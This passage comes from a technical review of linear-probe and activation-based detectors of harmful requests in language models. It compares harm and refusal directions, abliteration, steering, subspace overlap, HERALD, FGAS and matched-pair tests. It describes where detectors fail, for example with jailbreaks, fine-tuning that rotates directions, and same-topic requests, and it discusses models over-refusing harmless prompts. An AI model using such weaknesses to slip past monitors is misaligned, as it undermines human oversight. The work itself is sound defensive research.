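| WildGuard | 7B classifier | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B classifier | 0.994 | 0.932 |
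| Soft-AUC direction | probe, mean of 12 models | 0.982 | 0.797 |
| Difference of means | probe, mean of 12 models | 0.975 | 0.706 |
| Angle, fitted on both classes | probe, mean of 12 models | 0.962 | 0.607 |
| Latent Guard | probe | 0.959 | 0.576 |
| ShieldGemma | 9B classifier | 0.939 | 0.304 |
| Random direction | mean of 12 models | 0.64 | 0.03 |

The best classifiers clearly beat the probe. At a 1% false positive rate, WildGuard misses almost no harmful requests, while the probe misses one in five. The probe's advantage is speed, since the classifiers took 50 to 90 milliseconds per request.

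Google's classifier ShieldGemma, like the small probes, has a high AUROC but a low TPR at a 1% FPR. Its AUROC is 0.939, yet at that FPR it misses about 70% of harmful requests. If the scores for harmful and harmless requests followed bell curves of equal width, the same AUROC would imply a TPR of 0.44. ShieldGemma must therefore give unusually high scores to some harmless requests, and XSTest questions account for much of this. The probe does better here, but it has the advantage of having been fitted on two of the test collections.

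The random direction reaches an AUROC of 0.64 for two reasons. First, the study scores a reversed ranking as if the direction's sign were flipped, so no detector can score below 0.5. Second, harmful and harmless requests differ along many directions, so an arbitrary one picks up some of the difference. A modest AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a direction has much to do with harm.

All the test requests were undisguised single messages in English. Llorente-Saguer did not test adversarial suffixes (strings added to a request to defeat a model's safety training), harm that builds up over several turns, unusual writing styles or a switch of language. He expects the method to be most fragile on these. An extension to Qwen3.5 models of up to 9 billion parameters gave similar AUROCs but used the same kinds of request.

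### A detector fitted only on safe prompts

An earlier paper by the same author claimed that a detector needs no harmful examples at all. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, introduced LatentBiopsy, which takes the last-token hidden states of 200 Alpaca prompts and finds c, the direction of length one along which they vary most. It then measures the angle between each new hidden state h and that direction:

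θ = arccos(h·c / ‖h‖)

The 200 safe prompts give a mean angle μ₀ and a standard deviation σ₀. The harm score rises with ((θ − μ₀)/σ₀)², so the detector flags any prompt whose angle θ is unusually far above or below μ₀. Both directions matter because harmful prompts shifted the angle differently in the two model families. The average AdvBench prompt had an angle 2.4 standard deviations above the safe mean in the base version of Qwen3.5-0.8B and 2.5 below it in the base version of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

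On six variants of these two models, LatentBiopsy had an AUROC of at least 0.937 for AdvBench against Alpaca and 1.000 for AdvBench against XSTest. But at the threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts, it also flagged between 7% and 13% of the Alpaca prompts, depending on the model, as calculated from the precision Llorente-Saguer reports at that recall.

The 12-model study tested the same idea but stripped final punctuation and used the maximum over tokens instead of the last token. For AdvBench against Alpaca in the same two families, the AUROC fell from 0.94–0.96 to 0.55–0.64. Across all 12 models and all test collections, the average AUROC was 0.61, slightly worse than a random direction, and the TPR at 1% FPR never exceeded 0.012.

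Pooling, layer and punctuation all changed between the two papers, so the comparison can't show which change caused the collapse. Punctuation may well be the cause, because the LatentBiopsy paper describes no step that removes it. Without one, a last-token detector would have read a full stop at the end of every AdvBench prompt. This would also explain why the harmful prompts' angles were so similar, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.05 radians, against roughly 0.2 to 0.3 for the safe ones. Llorente-Saguer suspected something similar, naming AdvBench's narrow sentence template as the most likely cause. In Qwen3.5, the separation from XSTest was perfect at every layer, including the earliest, where the model has done little processing of what a prompt means.

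LatentBiopsy also chose its layer on the evaluation data, although this probably matters less, since every layer had an AUROC above 0.88. Its results are therefore poor evidence that safe prompts alone are enough to detect harmful ones. The evidence for a harm direction comes from the later study, which uses labelled examples of both classes and removes the punctuation.

### Two pooling rules, two directions

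The later study's directions still depend on how one reads the hidden states. In the four instruction-tuned models, the maximum over tokens gives a direction about 73° from that of the last token, which is read after the chat template, at the end of the whole input. The cosine between the two directions is about 0.3, roughly ten times what two random directions would have in spaces of this size, though Llorente-Saguer calls them near-orthogonal.

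Each direction also works on the other's hidden states. The last-token direction has an average AUROC of 0.940 on the maximum-pooled states, and the maximum-pooled direction averages 0.983 on the last-token states. This can happen when the classes are far apart, because even a poorly aligned direction then separates them well. For example, suppose the class means lie 10 units apart along one direction, and the hidden states in each class have a standard deviation of 1 unit in every direction. Along a second direction at 73° to the first, the means are still 10 × cos 73° ≈ 2.9 units apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.98.

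Llorente-Saguer then removed a direction from every hidden state by subtracting the projection onto it, and fitted a new direction to what remained. Removing the last-token direction changed the AUROC of maximum-pooled detection by at most 0.02, but lowered the AUROC under the last-token protocol by between 0.19 and 0.40. Under the main protocol, a detector refitted after removing that protocol's own direction had an average AUROC of only 0.598.

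These last two drops are weaker evidence than they seem for the paper's conclusion that each protocol concentrates the harm signal along one axis. A large drop is almost guaranteed however widely the signal was spread, because subtracting the difference of means makes the two fitted class averages identical, leaving no direction that separates the classes on average. The cross-protocol result is more informative because it shows that maximum-pooled detection does not depend on the last-token direction.

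A probe therefore finds a direction that separates the classes under one way of reading the model. Llorente-Saguer states that it does not identify the feature the model uses to recognise harm, which would require altering the hidden states and observing the effect. The choice of protocol also affects detection. On the four instruction-tuned models, the last token after the chat template gave an average TPR of 0.908 at 1% FPR, compared with 0.813 for the main protocol and 0.693 for the last token without the template.

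### Recognising harm and refusing it

Arditi and colleagues built their refusal direction in the same way as the last-token direction. Erasing it stopped refusals, and adding it to the hidden states of harmless instructions made the models refuse those instructions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later found that different kinds of refusal have geometrically distinct directions rather than a single shared one. However, pushing the hidden states along any of these directions had almost the same effect on how often the model refused.

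Since models usually refuse harmful requests, a direction that separates refused from accepted requests also separates harmful from harmless ones. Distinguishing harmfulness from refusal requires harmful requests that models accept and harmless ones that they refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied such cases in three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the hidden states for these cases with the average for refused harmful instructions and the average for accepted harmless ones.

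At the last token of the instruction, the hidden states of accepted harmful instructions were mostly closer to the harmful average, and those of refused harmless instructions were mostly closer to the harmless average. At the last token of the chat template, a few positions later, the hidden states instead grouped by whether the model refused. Removing the template tokens that follow the instruction also made the models refuse less often. For Llama 3 8B, the refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 96% to 59%.

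Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the two directions have different effects. They appended a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model would normally answer "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the hidden states tended to change the answer to "Yes", but when they added the refusal direction, the model still answered "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, it should also have pushed the answer towards "Yes".

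In Llorente-Saguer's abliterated models, which have had the refusal direction removed from their weights, the soft-AUC detector's average AUROC was only about 0.003 lower. The base models, which were not trained to refuse, also had AUROCs between 0.970 and 0.987. Recognition of harm therefore seems to develop largely during pretraining, and an outside detector can still use it after someone has disabled refusal. The TPR at 1% FPR was less stable, falling from 0.834 to 0.718 in Qwen2.5, although the confidence intervals overlap.

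The last template token gave the best TPR on plain requests, but a detector placed there might lose part of its signal on some jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals). Zhao and colleagues found that refusal dominates at that token, and that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely in place. Llorente-Saguer's test requests include no jailbreaks, so they can't test this possibility. The measurements also don't show whether the two pooling rules find separate features or two views of the same feature.

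### When training rotates the direction

A direction can also stop working when the model changes. Llorente-Saguer computed the difference-of-means direction from each base model and applied it to the instruction-tuned version at the same layer. The table compares this direction with one fitted on the instruction-tuned model.

| Family | Angle between the two directions | AUROC, own direction | AUROC, base direction | TPR at 1% FPR, own direction | TPR at 1% FPR, base direction |
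|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.643 | 0.597 |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.821 | 0.815 |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.988 | 0.978 | 0.827 | 0.754 |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.979 | 0.922 | 0.751 | 0.175 |

In three families, the base model's direction still works nearly as well after instruction tuning as a new one. But in Gemma-3, instruction tuning rotated the direction by 73°, and the TPR fell from 0.751 to 0.175. Applying the instruction-tuned model's direction to the base model also fails, with a TPR of 0.179. Harmful and harmless requests are still separable in every Gemma-3 variant, since each variant's own direction has an AUROC of about 0.97 or higher.

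Some of Gemma-3's angle could be sampling noise, because each direction comes from only 100 requests per class. But the directions in the other families came from equally small samples and rotated by 39° at most, so noise is unlikely to explain most of it. Llorente-Saguer has no explanation for why Gemma-3 differs. Abliteration rotated the instruction-tuned models' directions much less, by 11° to 42° across the four families.

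A developer who fine-tunes a model should therefore refit the direction as well as the threshold. The old direction's AUROC could be misleading, since 0.922 looks acceptable even though the detector misses more than 80% of harmful requests at a 1% FPR.

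## From one direction to a subspace: harm categories, overlap with harmless prompts, and layers

A single direction fitted to all kinds of harmful requests could miss a category whose requests lie in a different direction. Shah and colleagues trained 55 category probes, which show how similar the directions for different harms are.

### Fifty-five probes and one dominant direction

They took 55 subcategories from CategoricalHarmfulQA, a dataset of harmful questions, and used ten questions from each. For every subcategory k and every layer, they trained a linear probe to separate the tokens of those ten questions from the tokens of ten Alpaca instructions. The probe's output is

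f_k(x) = σ(w_k·x + b_k)

Here x is the attention output for one token, b_k is a learned offset, and the weight vector w_k is the harm direction for that subcategory.

On held-out data, the probes were about as accurate in Qwen2 7B as in Llama 3.1 8B, with mean AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.97. Accuracy barely differed between subcategories. Each probe had only 20 prompts and the test set was a tenth of the data, so these results are based on very little text. The probes were less accurate on unfamiliar data, mostly because they missed harmful requests. When judged by the highest of the 55 probe outputs, most problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, were correctly classified as harmless, but many HarmBench requests were missed in Llama's early and late layers, and still more in Qwen2.

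The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of the 55 stacked weight vectors measure how much of the stack lies along each of a set of perpendicular axes. The effective rank K is the smallest number of axes that hold a share τ of the total squared length, or "energy":

K = smallest m for which (σ₁² + … + σ_m²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ

At τ = 0.95, K was 1 in every layer of Llama except the second-to-last. Qwen2 gave a similar result only at lower values of τ.

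A constructed example shows how closely the directions must agree for this to happen. Suppose each of the 55 directions w_k is the sum of a shared part of length a and a category-specific part of length 1, and all these parts are perpendicular to one another. The first axis then holds (55a² + 1)/(55a² + 55) of the energy. This fraction reaches 95% when a is about 4.3, and any two of the directions are then only 18° apart.

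The words with the highest probe scores also suggest that the probes for different harm categories have a large part in common. The top-ten lists for weapons and data theft share nine words, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the", although the lists come from different layers. The remaining differences between categories do not follow subject matter, since clustering the weight vectors did not recover the dataset's broader groups.

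The training data may explain much of this. Every probe contrasts harmful questions from one dataset with everyday instructions from another, so all 55 can rely on any difference between the datasets, including style. Probes trained to tell fraud questions from harmless questions about banking might point in more varied directions. A few probes could also differ from the rest even when the rank is 1. If all 55 vectors had equal length and 53 pointed the same way, the other two could be perpendicular to them and to each other, and the first axis would still hold 96% of the energy.

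The dominant direction also doesn't contain all the information about harm. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the hidden states and trained a new probe on what remained, mean accuracy in Llama fell only from about 0.90 to 0.87. Llorente-Saguer found larger drops, but after removing the direction between the class averages. Removing a trained probe's direction usually leaves a gap between those averages.

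### Removing the subspace and steering along it

Shah and colleagues also intervened on these directions while Llama answered 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Llama gave 89 safe responses without intervention, and 91 both when they removed the dominant direction from its hidden states and when they removed all 55. A difference of two responses is well within chance. If the model relied on these directions to recognise harm, removing them should have made it refuse less often.

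Steering had a much larger effect. It subtracts a multiple α of the dominant direction v and restores the original length:

x′ = ‖x‖ · (x − αv) / ‖x − αv‖

At the best steering strength, all of Llama's responses were safe, with a small loss of accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Steering also cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, from 94% to 50%. In Qwen2, the attack succeeded every time, with or without steering. We can infer little about detection from these results, since a strong push can change a model's behaviour even along a direction that it doesn't normally use.

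The subspace score ‖Uᵀ(h − μ)‖² weights every axis equally. A detector that uses the full span of the 55 directions therefore gives each of the 54 minor axes as much weight as the dominant one, although together those 54 hold at most 5% of the energy. Because the effective rank is 1, a single signed projection is the natural choice.

Even that projection can react to words more than to meaning. The probes scored "weapons" at 0.92 in a sentence about a chef's kitchen knives and "threat" at 0.85 in a thunderstorm warning.

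### Measuring overlap with principal angles

How much harmless content shows up in a harm subspace depends on the angles between that subspace and the directions along which harmless requests vary. Let the columns of U be an orthonormal basis for the harm subspace, and let the columns of V be one for the harmless subspace, which those directions span. The singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on.

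Take two planes in a four-dimensional space. The harm plane has axes (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and the harmless plane has axes (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Then

UᵀV = [0.8 0; 0 0]

The singular values are 0.8 and 0, so the principal angles are 37° and 90°. Moving a harmless request's hidden state one unit from the reference point μ along the first harmless axis adds 0.8² = 0.64 to its squared subspace score, while moving it along the second adds nothing. Singular values are needed because the individual cosines, which are the entries of UᵀV, depend on the choice of axes. If the axes were instead the two diagonals of the harmless plane, the non-zero entries would both be 0.57, but the singular values would still be 0.8 and 0.

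### Harmless prompts in the harmful subspace

*ProSafePrune* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies this overlap in models that refuse too many harmless requests. It focuses on benign prompts it calls pseudo-harmful, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room. According to the paper, these prompts project onto both the harmful and the harmless subspace.

They first trained probes on clearly harmful and clearly harmless instructions and applied them to pseudo-harmful ones. In the early layers, where wording dominates, the probes gave these prompts a high probability of being harmful. The middle layers separated them better from harmful prompts. In the later layers, the probability rose again in Llama 2 7B but stayed low in Llama 3 8B. Llama 2 also refused 38.5% of the prompts in PHTest, a pseudo-harmful test set, compared with 10.5% for Llama 3. Two models are too few to establish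 a link between the later-layer probabilities and refusals, but the pattern suggests that reading a middle layer could reduce false alarms. Even there, the groups were far from distinct. In Llama 2, the average silhouette score, which measures how well clusters separate, was no higher than about 0.06 out of a maximum of 1.

To isolate the overlap, Chen and colleagues ran a singular value decomposition on the activations from each of three sets of prompts. This gave them three projection matrices, each of which keeps only the part of a vector inside one subspace. They combined these as

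Ω = (I − Π_harmless) · Π_harmful · Π_pseudo

The matrices act from right to left. The first keeps the part of a vector in the pseudo-harmful subspace, the second keeps what also lies in the harmful subspace, and the third removes anything in the harmless subspace. Chen and colleagues then replaced selected weight matrices W with (I − λΩ)W, where λ sets the strength of the edit.

Removing the shared part raised Llama 2 7B's average compliance on four pseudo-harmful test sets from 49% to 85%. Refusals fell only from 100% to 98.5% on AdvBench and from 96% to 94% on JailbreakBench. The probes also gave pseudo-harmful prompts lower harm probabilities from the edited layers onward. This is stronger evidence than a measured overlap, because the removal reduced false refusals much more than correct ones.

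### What "not linearly distinct" means

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) draw a more pessimistic conclusion from five Llama and Qwen models. Most of their experiments examine weight updates (changes to a model's parameters during training) rather than the hidden states that a detector uses.

The researchers found the main directions in which a base model's weights differed from those of its aligned version. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on maths problems or on harmful answers, keeping only the part of each update that lay along those directions. This part improved maths and increased harmfulness more than a random selection of the same size did, but the two effects were not obviously equal. In Llama 2 7B, with a quarter of the directions kept, maths accuracy was 0.24, compared with 0.23 for the random selection, and harmfulness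 on a five-point scale was 2.34, compared with 1.91. When the training data mixed maths with harmful answers, removing the alignment directions from the update reduced both maths accuracy and harmfulness.

In a final experiment, on hidden states, the researchers gave models 5,000 maths prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets, and found the main directions of each set's hidden states. They measured overlap as the average squared cosine of the principal angles, which would be (0.64 + 0)/2 = 0.32 for the two planes above. The maths prompts overlapped with the harmful ones far more than random subspaces would on average, and sometimes more than the two harmful sets overlapped with each other.

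The overlap doesn't prove Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion that safety is not linearly separable. Suppose harmless requests have hidden states (10, 0) and (−10, 0), and harmful ones have (10, 1) and (−10, 1). Both sets have the same main direction, (1, 0), so their overlap is 1, yet the second coordinate separates them perfectly. The main directions are those along which hidden states are large or vary most, and they may have little to do with harm. The overlap is a good reason not to build a detector from the main directions of harmful prompts alone, but a direction fitted to the difference between the classes could still work, like those that ranked requests well in Llorente-Saguer's 12 models.

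| Study | Claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 55 harm directions nearly coincide | Activations |
| Chen and colleagues | Pseudo-harmful prompts share components with both classes | Activations |
| Chen and colleagues | Removing the shared part reduces false refusals | An edit to the weights, based on activations |
| Ponkshe and colleagues | Alignment directions strengthen both useful and harmful learning | Weight updates |
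| Ponkshe and colleagues | Main directions of maths and harmful prompts overlap | Activations |

### HERALD: following the score through the layers

Instead of adding directions within one layer, a detector can use one direction from each layer. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, built such a detector, HERALD, and presented it at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. At each layer they compute

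v = S⁻¹(μ_harm − μ_benign), scaled to length one

S is the covariance within the two classes, so the formula gives less weight to directions in which requests of the same class differ a lot. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, with an adjustment that keeps S⁻¹ stable when there are fewer examples than dimensions. The score at each layer is the cosine between v and the last token's hidden state.

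HERALD summarises the resulting sequence of scores in seven numbers:

- the final score
- the mean score
- the total rise from first layer to last
- the average curvature
- the share of steps on which the score rises
- the first layer where the score passes a set level (the onset)
- the score at that layer

For example, the sequences 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.4 have the same final score and total rise. But the first rises on all four steps and the second on only three, and their average curvatures are 0 and 0.5. A small neural network with 288 parameters turns the seven numbers into a decision. The directions add another 131,072 fitted numbers in a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions.

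Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, and tested it on eight benchmarks with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with the TPR, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes. HERALD's best average was 89.3, with OLMo2 7B, compared with 87.8 for the best of four separate safety classifiers. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, HERALD scored 98.4 with OLMo2, and the best classifier scored 96.9. With the other three models, HERALD scored between 92.1 and 95.8, below the best classifier, although Mohammad and Bayazıt say that it beats all four classifiers there with every model.

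The comparison with simpler detectors shows how much the sequence adds:

| Detector | Average F1, Llama 3.1 8B | Average F1, OLMo2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions at every layer | 77.2 | 79.9 |
| Harm direction, final layer only | 84.7 | 87.8 |
| Harm direction, best single layer in hindsight | 85.5 | 88.5 |
| Harm directions at every layer, raw scores | 85.2 | 88.4 |
| Harm directions at every layer, seven features | 86.3 | 89.3 |

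The full detector gains less than one point over the best single layer, and using the raw scores from all layers gives no improvement. Random directions reach 77 to 80, which means that much of the performance doesn't depend on finding a harm direction.

Mohammad and Bayazıt argue that HERALD works well on jailbreaks because these prompts reveal their intent gradually. But they reveal it across tokens, not across the layers that make up HERALD's sequence. Jailbreaks also had the earliest onset, around layer 7 in Llama versus layer 14 for direct harmful requests. Since early layers mostly reflect wording, HERALD may be detecting the typical phrasing of jailbreaks.

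Some evidence suggests that the model uses these directions. Removing the harm direction at the layer where the score rose most steeply cut Llama's refusals of jailbreak prompts from 94.5% to 61%. Removing it at an early or late layer had much less effect. Shah and colleagues saw no such drop, but they used attention outputs and a different kind of probe.

The average FPR over seven harmless benchmarks was between 1.1% and 1.4%, depending on the model. The FPR was zero on GSM8K and on programming tasks, but between 2.9% and 6.1% on Alpaca, whose everyday instructions are probably closest to ordinary use. None of the seven consists of hard benign prompts. The paper also tests HERALD on XSTest, which contains such prompts, but reports only an F1 score, which isn't enough to calculate the FPR.

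### FGAS: reading feed-forward outputs

*Detecting What Queries Seek* (Luo, Wei and Zhao, 2026) presents FGAS, a detector that reads only what one layer's feed-forward network (the small neural network that follows the attention step) adds to the residual stream. Luo and colleagues think the full residual stream blurs the signal because it contains everything that earlier layers have added. Researchers often interpret the feed-forward network as a memory that matches its input against stored patterns and adds the associated content. Luo and colleagues expect a disguised harmful request to match many of the same patterns as a plain one.

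FGAS averages the feed-forward outputs over a prompt's tokens, subtracts the overall mean, and keeps the 96 axes along which 505 AdvBench and 505 Alpaca prompts vary most. It then compares the resulting vector z with the average harmful vector c_harm and the average harmless vector c_benign, and flags the prompt if

cos(z, c_harm) − cos(z, c_benign) ≥ θ

This detector uses 96 axes but is close to one with a single direction. The two classes are the same size and the data is centred on their joint mean, so c_benign = −c_harm. The left-hand side therefore equals 2cos(z, c_harm), where c_harm points along the difference of means within the 96 axes. The threshold for Qwen3-8B is 0.01, so FGAS flags any prompt whose z is within about 89.7° of c_harm.

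When a request is flagged, FGAS adds a refusal direction to the hidden states. Luo and colleagues tested the combined system on JailbreakBench requests disguised by five jailbreak methods. The share of attacks that failed rose from 66% to 98% in Phi4-mini, from 44% to 97% in Gemma3-4B and from 44% to 98% in Qwen3-8B. Replacing the feed-forward outputs with the residual stream made the system worse. Shah and colleagues likewise found that attention outputs generalised somewhat better than the residual stream, so the output of a single step may indicate harm more clearly than the running total.

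Luo and colleagues report no FPR for the detector. The nearest figure is how often the steered model still answers the 250 safe XSTest prompts, which fell from 90.0% to 86.0% in Phi4-mini, from 97.2% to 96.4% in Gemma3 and from 95.2% to 94.0% in Qwen3, or by ten, two and three prompts. The detector may have flagged more, because a model can still answer a flagged prompt and would have refused some flagged prompts anyway. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, the models' win rates against a reference model fell by 4 to 4.5 percentage points. The models always chose the most likely next token, so their answers should have changed only when the detector flagged a prompt. The detector therefore probably flagged some of these ordinary instructions, although noise in the automated judging could also have contributed to the drop.

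FGAS averages over tokens and HERALD reads the last one, so their harm directions could differ even in the same model.

### When several directions beat one

Using several directions helps when different kinds of harm lie along different axes. Suppose harmless scores have a standard deviation of 1 along every axis, and each category of harmful request is shifted by 3 along its own axis, perpendicular to the others. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 1% for three detectors. The first uses the projection onto the average of the category directions, the second uses the highest projection onto any one of them, and the third uses the squared length of the projection onto their span.

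| Harm categories | Average direction | Highest projection | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one axis | 75% | 75% | 66% |
| Two perpendicular axes | 42% | 67% | 55% |
| Ten perpendicular axes | 8% | 47% | 26% |

With ten separate harm categories, the average direction detects almost no harmful requests, because the requests in each category shift less than one unit along it. Taking the highest projection onto any one category's direction works much better. It also beats the squared length, which grows with harmless variation in both directions along every axis.

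With the same numbers, adding unnecessary directions lowers the TPR. If all harm lies on one axis and the builder adds nine more, the TPR falls from 75% to 47% when the score is the highest projection, or to 26% when it is the squared length. The new axes contain no harm signal, but harmless requests still vary along them, so the threshold has to rise to keep the FPR at 1%.

The low rank that Shah and colleagues found suggests that explicit harms share most of their signal, which favours using one direction. The case for using several is strongest for diffuse harms such as social stereotypes. In HERALD's results for Llama, the score rose on only 58% of layer-to-layer steps for social stereotypes, compared with 83% for jailbreaks and 49% for harmless prompts. Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest using several directions for diffuse harms but have not tested this.

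In practice, the downside of an extra direction could be larger than the table shows. A direction fitted to cyber-attack requests will probably also respond to computer security in general, so harmless security questions may score high on it. Testing for this requires harmful and harmless requests on the same topic.

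## Harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic

In a broad test set, harmful and harmless requests usually differ in subject as well as in what they ask for. AdvBench has many requests about bombs and malware, and Alpaca has many about everyday tasks, so a detector that reacts only to dangerous subjects will do well on both. A matched pair removes this advantage because both requests have the same subject and a similar form, but only one asks for something harmful. A made-up example is "Write an email that gets an accountant to send her password to a fake helpdesk" and "List the warning signs in an email that asks an accountant to send her password to a fake helpdesk".

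Schwarz's *The Entanglement Wall* (first version July 2026) is the most direct test of activation-based detectors on such pairs. The results here come from the revised version. Schwarz fitted five detectors on broad data and applied them, with their thresholds unchanged, to 450 matched pairs. In the main set of pairs, the detectors flagged nearly all the harmful requests, but also between 69% and 99% of the harmless ones.

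### Five detectors and 450 pairs

Each detector uses the hidden states of a different model: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral Small 24B or Qwen 2.5 32B. The Llama and Qwen 7B models are abliterated, but this probably matters little, since abliteration barely changed the AUROC in Llorente-Saguer's experiments. The harm direction is the difference between the means for 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca requests, with max pooling over tokens.

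Schwarz sets the threshold at the fifth percentile of the scores of 100 harmful requests, so about 95% of similar harmful requests should score above it. This is the "catch 95%" rule from the worked example. The rule uses no harmless requests, so it doesn't limit the FPR.

On broad data, this did not seem to matter. The AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999, and the detectors caught between 302 and 313 of the 320 AdvBench requests that Schwarz held out. They flagged at most 3 of the 250 safe XSTest questions. These results alone would suggest that the detectors rarely flag harmless requests that sound alarming.

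The abstract of the paper's first version suggests much worse performance on XSTest because it describes a different sensor. That sensor compares hidden states from the first words of the model's reply with stored examples of harmful and harmless replies. In the three smaller models, it flagged 63% to 70% of the XSTest questions.

Schwarz names the four sets of matched pairs after their size: Twin-43, Twin-70, Twin-120 and Twin-217. Twin-70 is the main set and has seven pairs in each of ten categories. A compressed version of Qwen 2.5 32B drafted two candidate pairs for each of the 70 places, with 20 to 38 words per request. Schwarz reviewed the 140 candidate pairs blind, accepted 132 unchanged, and then used a fixed rule to select one for each place.

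A request counts as harmful if carrying it out would materially help someone do harm. It doesn't count as harmful just because it contains dangerous vocabulary, or harmful material that the user wants to translate, moderate or inspect for defensive purposes. The harmless requests are for legitimate work such as research, moderation, administration or prevention.

No second person checked these labels. As a partial substitute, Schwarz had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, judge each request separately. Its judgments matched 97% of the harmful labels and 91% of the harmless ones. Removing the pairs with contradicted or uncertain labels changed the AUROCs by at most 0.023 and the false-positive rates by at most 3.6 percentage points, so labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain false-positive rates of 69% and above.

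The matching of the pairs is less reliable than the labels. When GPT-5.6 Sol saw both requests in a pair together, it judged that 93% of pairs shared a topic but only 72% had a similar form. A classifier trained on the pairs could therefore learn differences in form instead of the difference in harm.

### What the unchanged thresholds do

On Twin-70, the AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860, depending on the model. The TPR stayed between 0.943 and 1.000, but the FPR was between 0.686 and 0.986, so the detectors flagged 48 to 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

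The other three sets gave similar results. Each cell below contains the TPR followed by the FPR.

| Model | Twin-43 | Twin-120 | Twin-217 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.93 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.62 | 0.89 / 0.62 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.84 / 0.47 | 0.89 / 0.51 | 0.88 / 0.50 |

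In three of the five models, the threshold is below almost every score in these sets, so the detector flags almost every request. The detector for Llama flagged all 217 harmful requests in Twin-217 and 216 of the 217 harmless ones. Its perfect TPR doesn't show that it can distinguish the two, because a detector that flags every request also has a perfect TPR. The two Qwen detectors do better, but they still flag about half or more of the harmless requests.

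The same thresholds may have worked so well on XSTest because many of its questions use an alarming word in an innocent sense, while the harmless requests in the matched pairs really are about phishing, fraud or propaganda. Length could also contribute, because the matched requests are longer than a typical XSTest question, and taking the maximum over more tokens can raise the coordinates of the pooled vector but not lower them. Whether this raises the harm score depends on the direction, and the comparison with XSTest can't separate the effect of length from that of topic.

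The matched requests score high as a group, so the old threshold is in the wrong place. The harmful and harmless scores also overlap. As in the worked example, moving the threshold fixes the first problem but not the overlap.

### Why ordering each pair correctly is not enough

Within a pair, the detectors usually give the harmful request the higher score, doing so in 83% of the Twin-70 pairs for Llama and in 93% for three of the other models. Three made-up pairs show how a detector can order pairs this well and still have no good threshold.

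| Topic | Harmless request's score | Harmful request's score |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing passwords | 7 | 9 |
| Investment fraud | 4 | 6 |
| Fake product reviews | 1 | 3 |

The harmful request scores two points higher in every pair, so the ranking within pairs is perfect. But the harmless request about passwords scores 7, higher than the harmful requests about fraud and reviews. With a threshold of 2, the detector catches all three harmful requests but flags two harmless ones. At 5, it misses one harmful request and flags one harmless one, and at 8 it misses two and flags none. It makes two mistakes in six decisions at each of these thresholds, and no other threshold does better. The AUROC, which compares every harmful request with every harmless one, is only 6/9, or 0.67.

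In this example, the topic affects the score more than the harm does. Subtracting one partner's score from the other's cancels the topic's contribution, which is why the pair ranking is perfect. A deployed detector can't do this because it receives each request without a partner.

Schwarz checked whether the specific topic affects the real scores by shuffling the harmless requests among pairs in the same category. A harmful request about one kind of fraud might be compared with a harmless request about another kind. If only the broad category mattered, shuffling would make no difference on average.

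| Model | Pairs ordered correctly | After shuffling partners | Overlap of the middle 80% of scores | Harmless requests above the median harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.829 | 0.712 | 0.54 | 14 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.886 | 0.757 | 0.48 | 11 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.929 | 0.855 | 0.33 | 3 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.929 | 0.825 | 0.35 | 3 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.929 | 0.880 | 0.26 | 2 of 70 |

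Shuffling lowered the pair ranking in every model. The drop is too large to be chance in the first four models and borderline in Qwen 2.5 32B (p = 0.05). So the two requests in a pair share something more specific than their category that raises or lowers both scores. This is most likely their topic, though their shared form could also contribute. The larger models are not clearly better on these measures, since Qwen 2.5 7B does about as well as Mistral Small 24B.

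Medical statisticians have a standard way to handle a test whose results depend on something other than the disease, such as the patient's age. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* describes ROC curves and thresholds that vary with such a covariate. With topic as the covariate, the three made-up pairs can have thresholds of 8, 5 and 2, and the detector makes no mistakes. But the detector would have to recognise the topic of each request, and the operator would need calibration requests for every topic.

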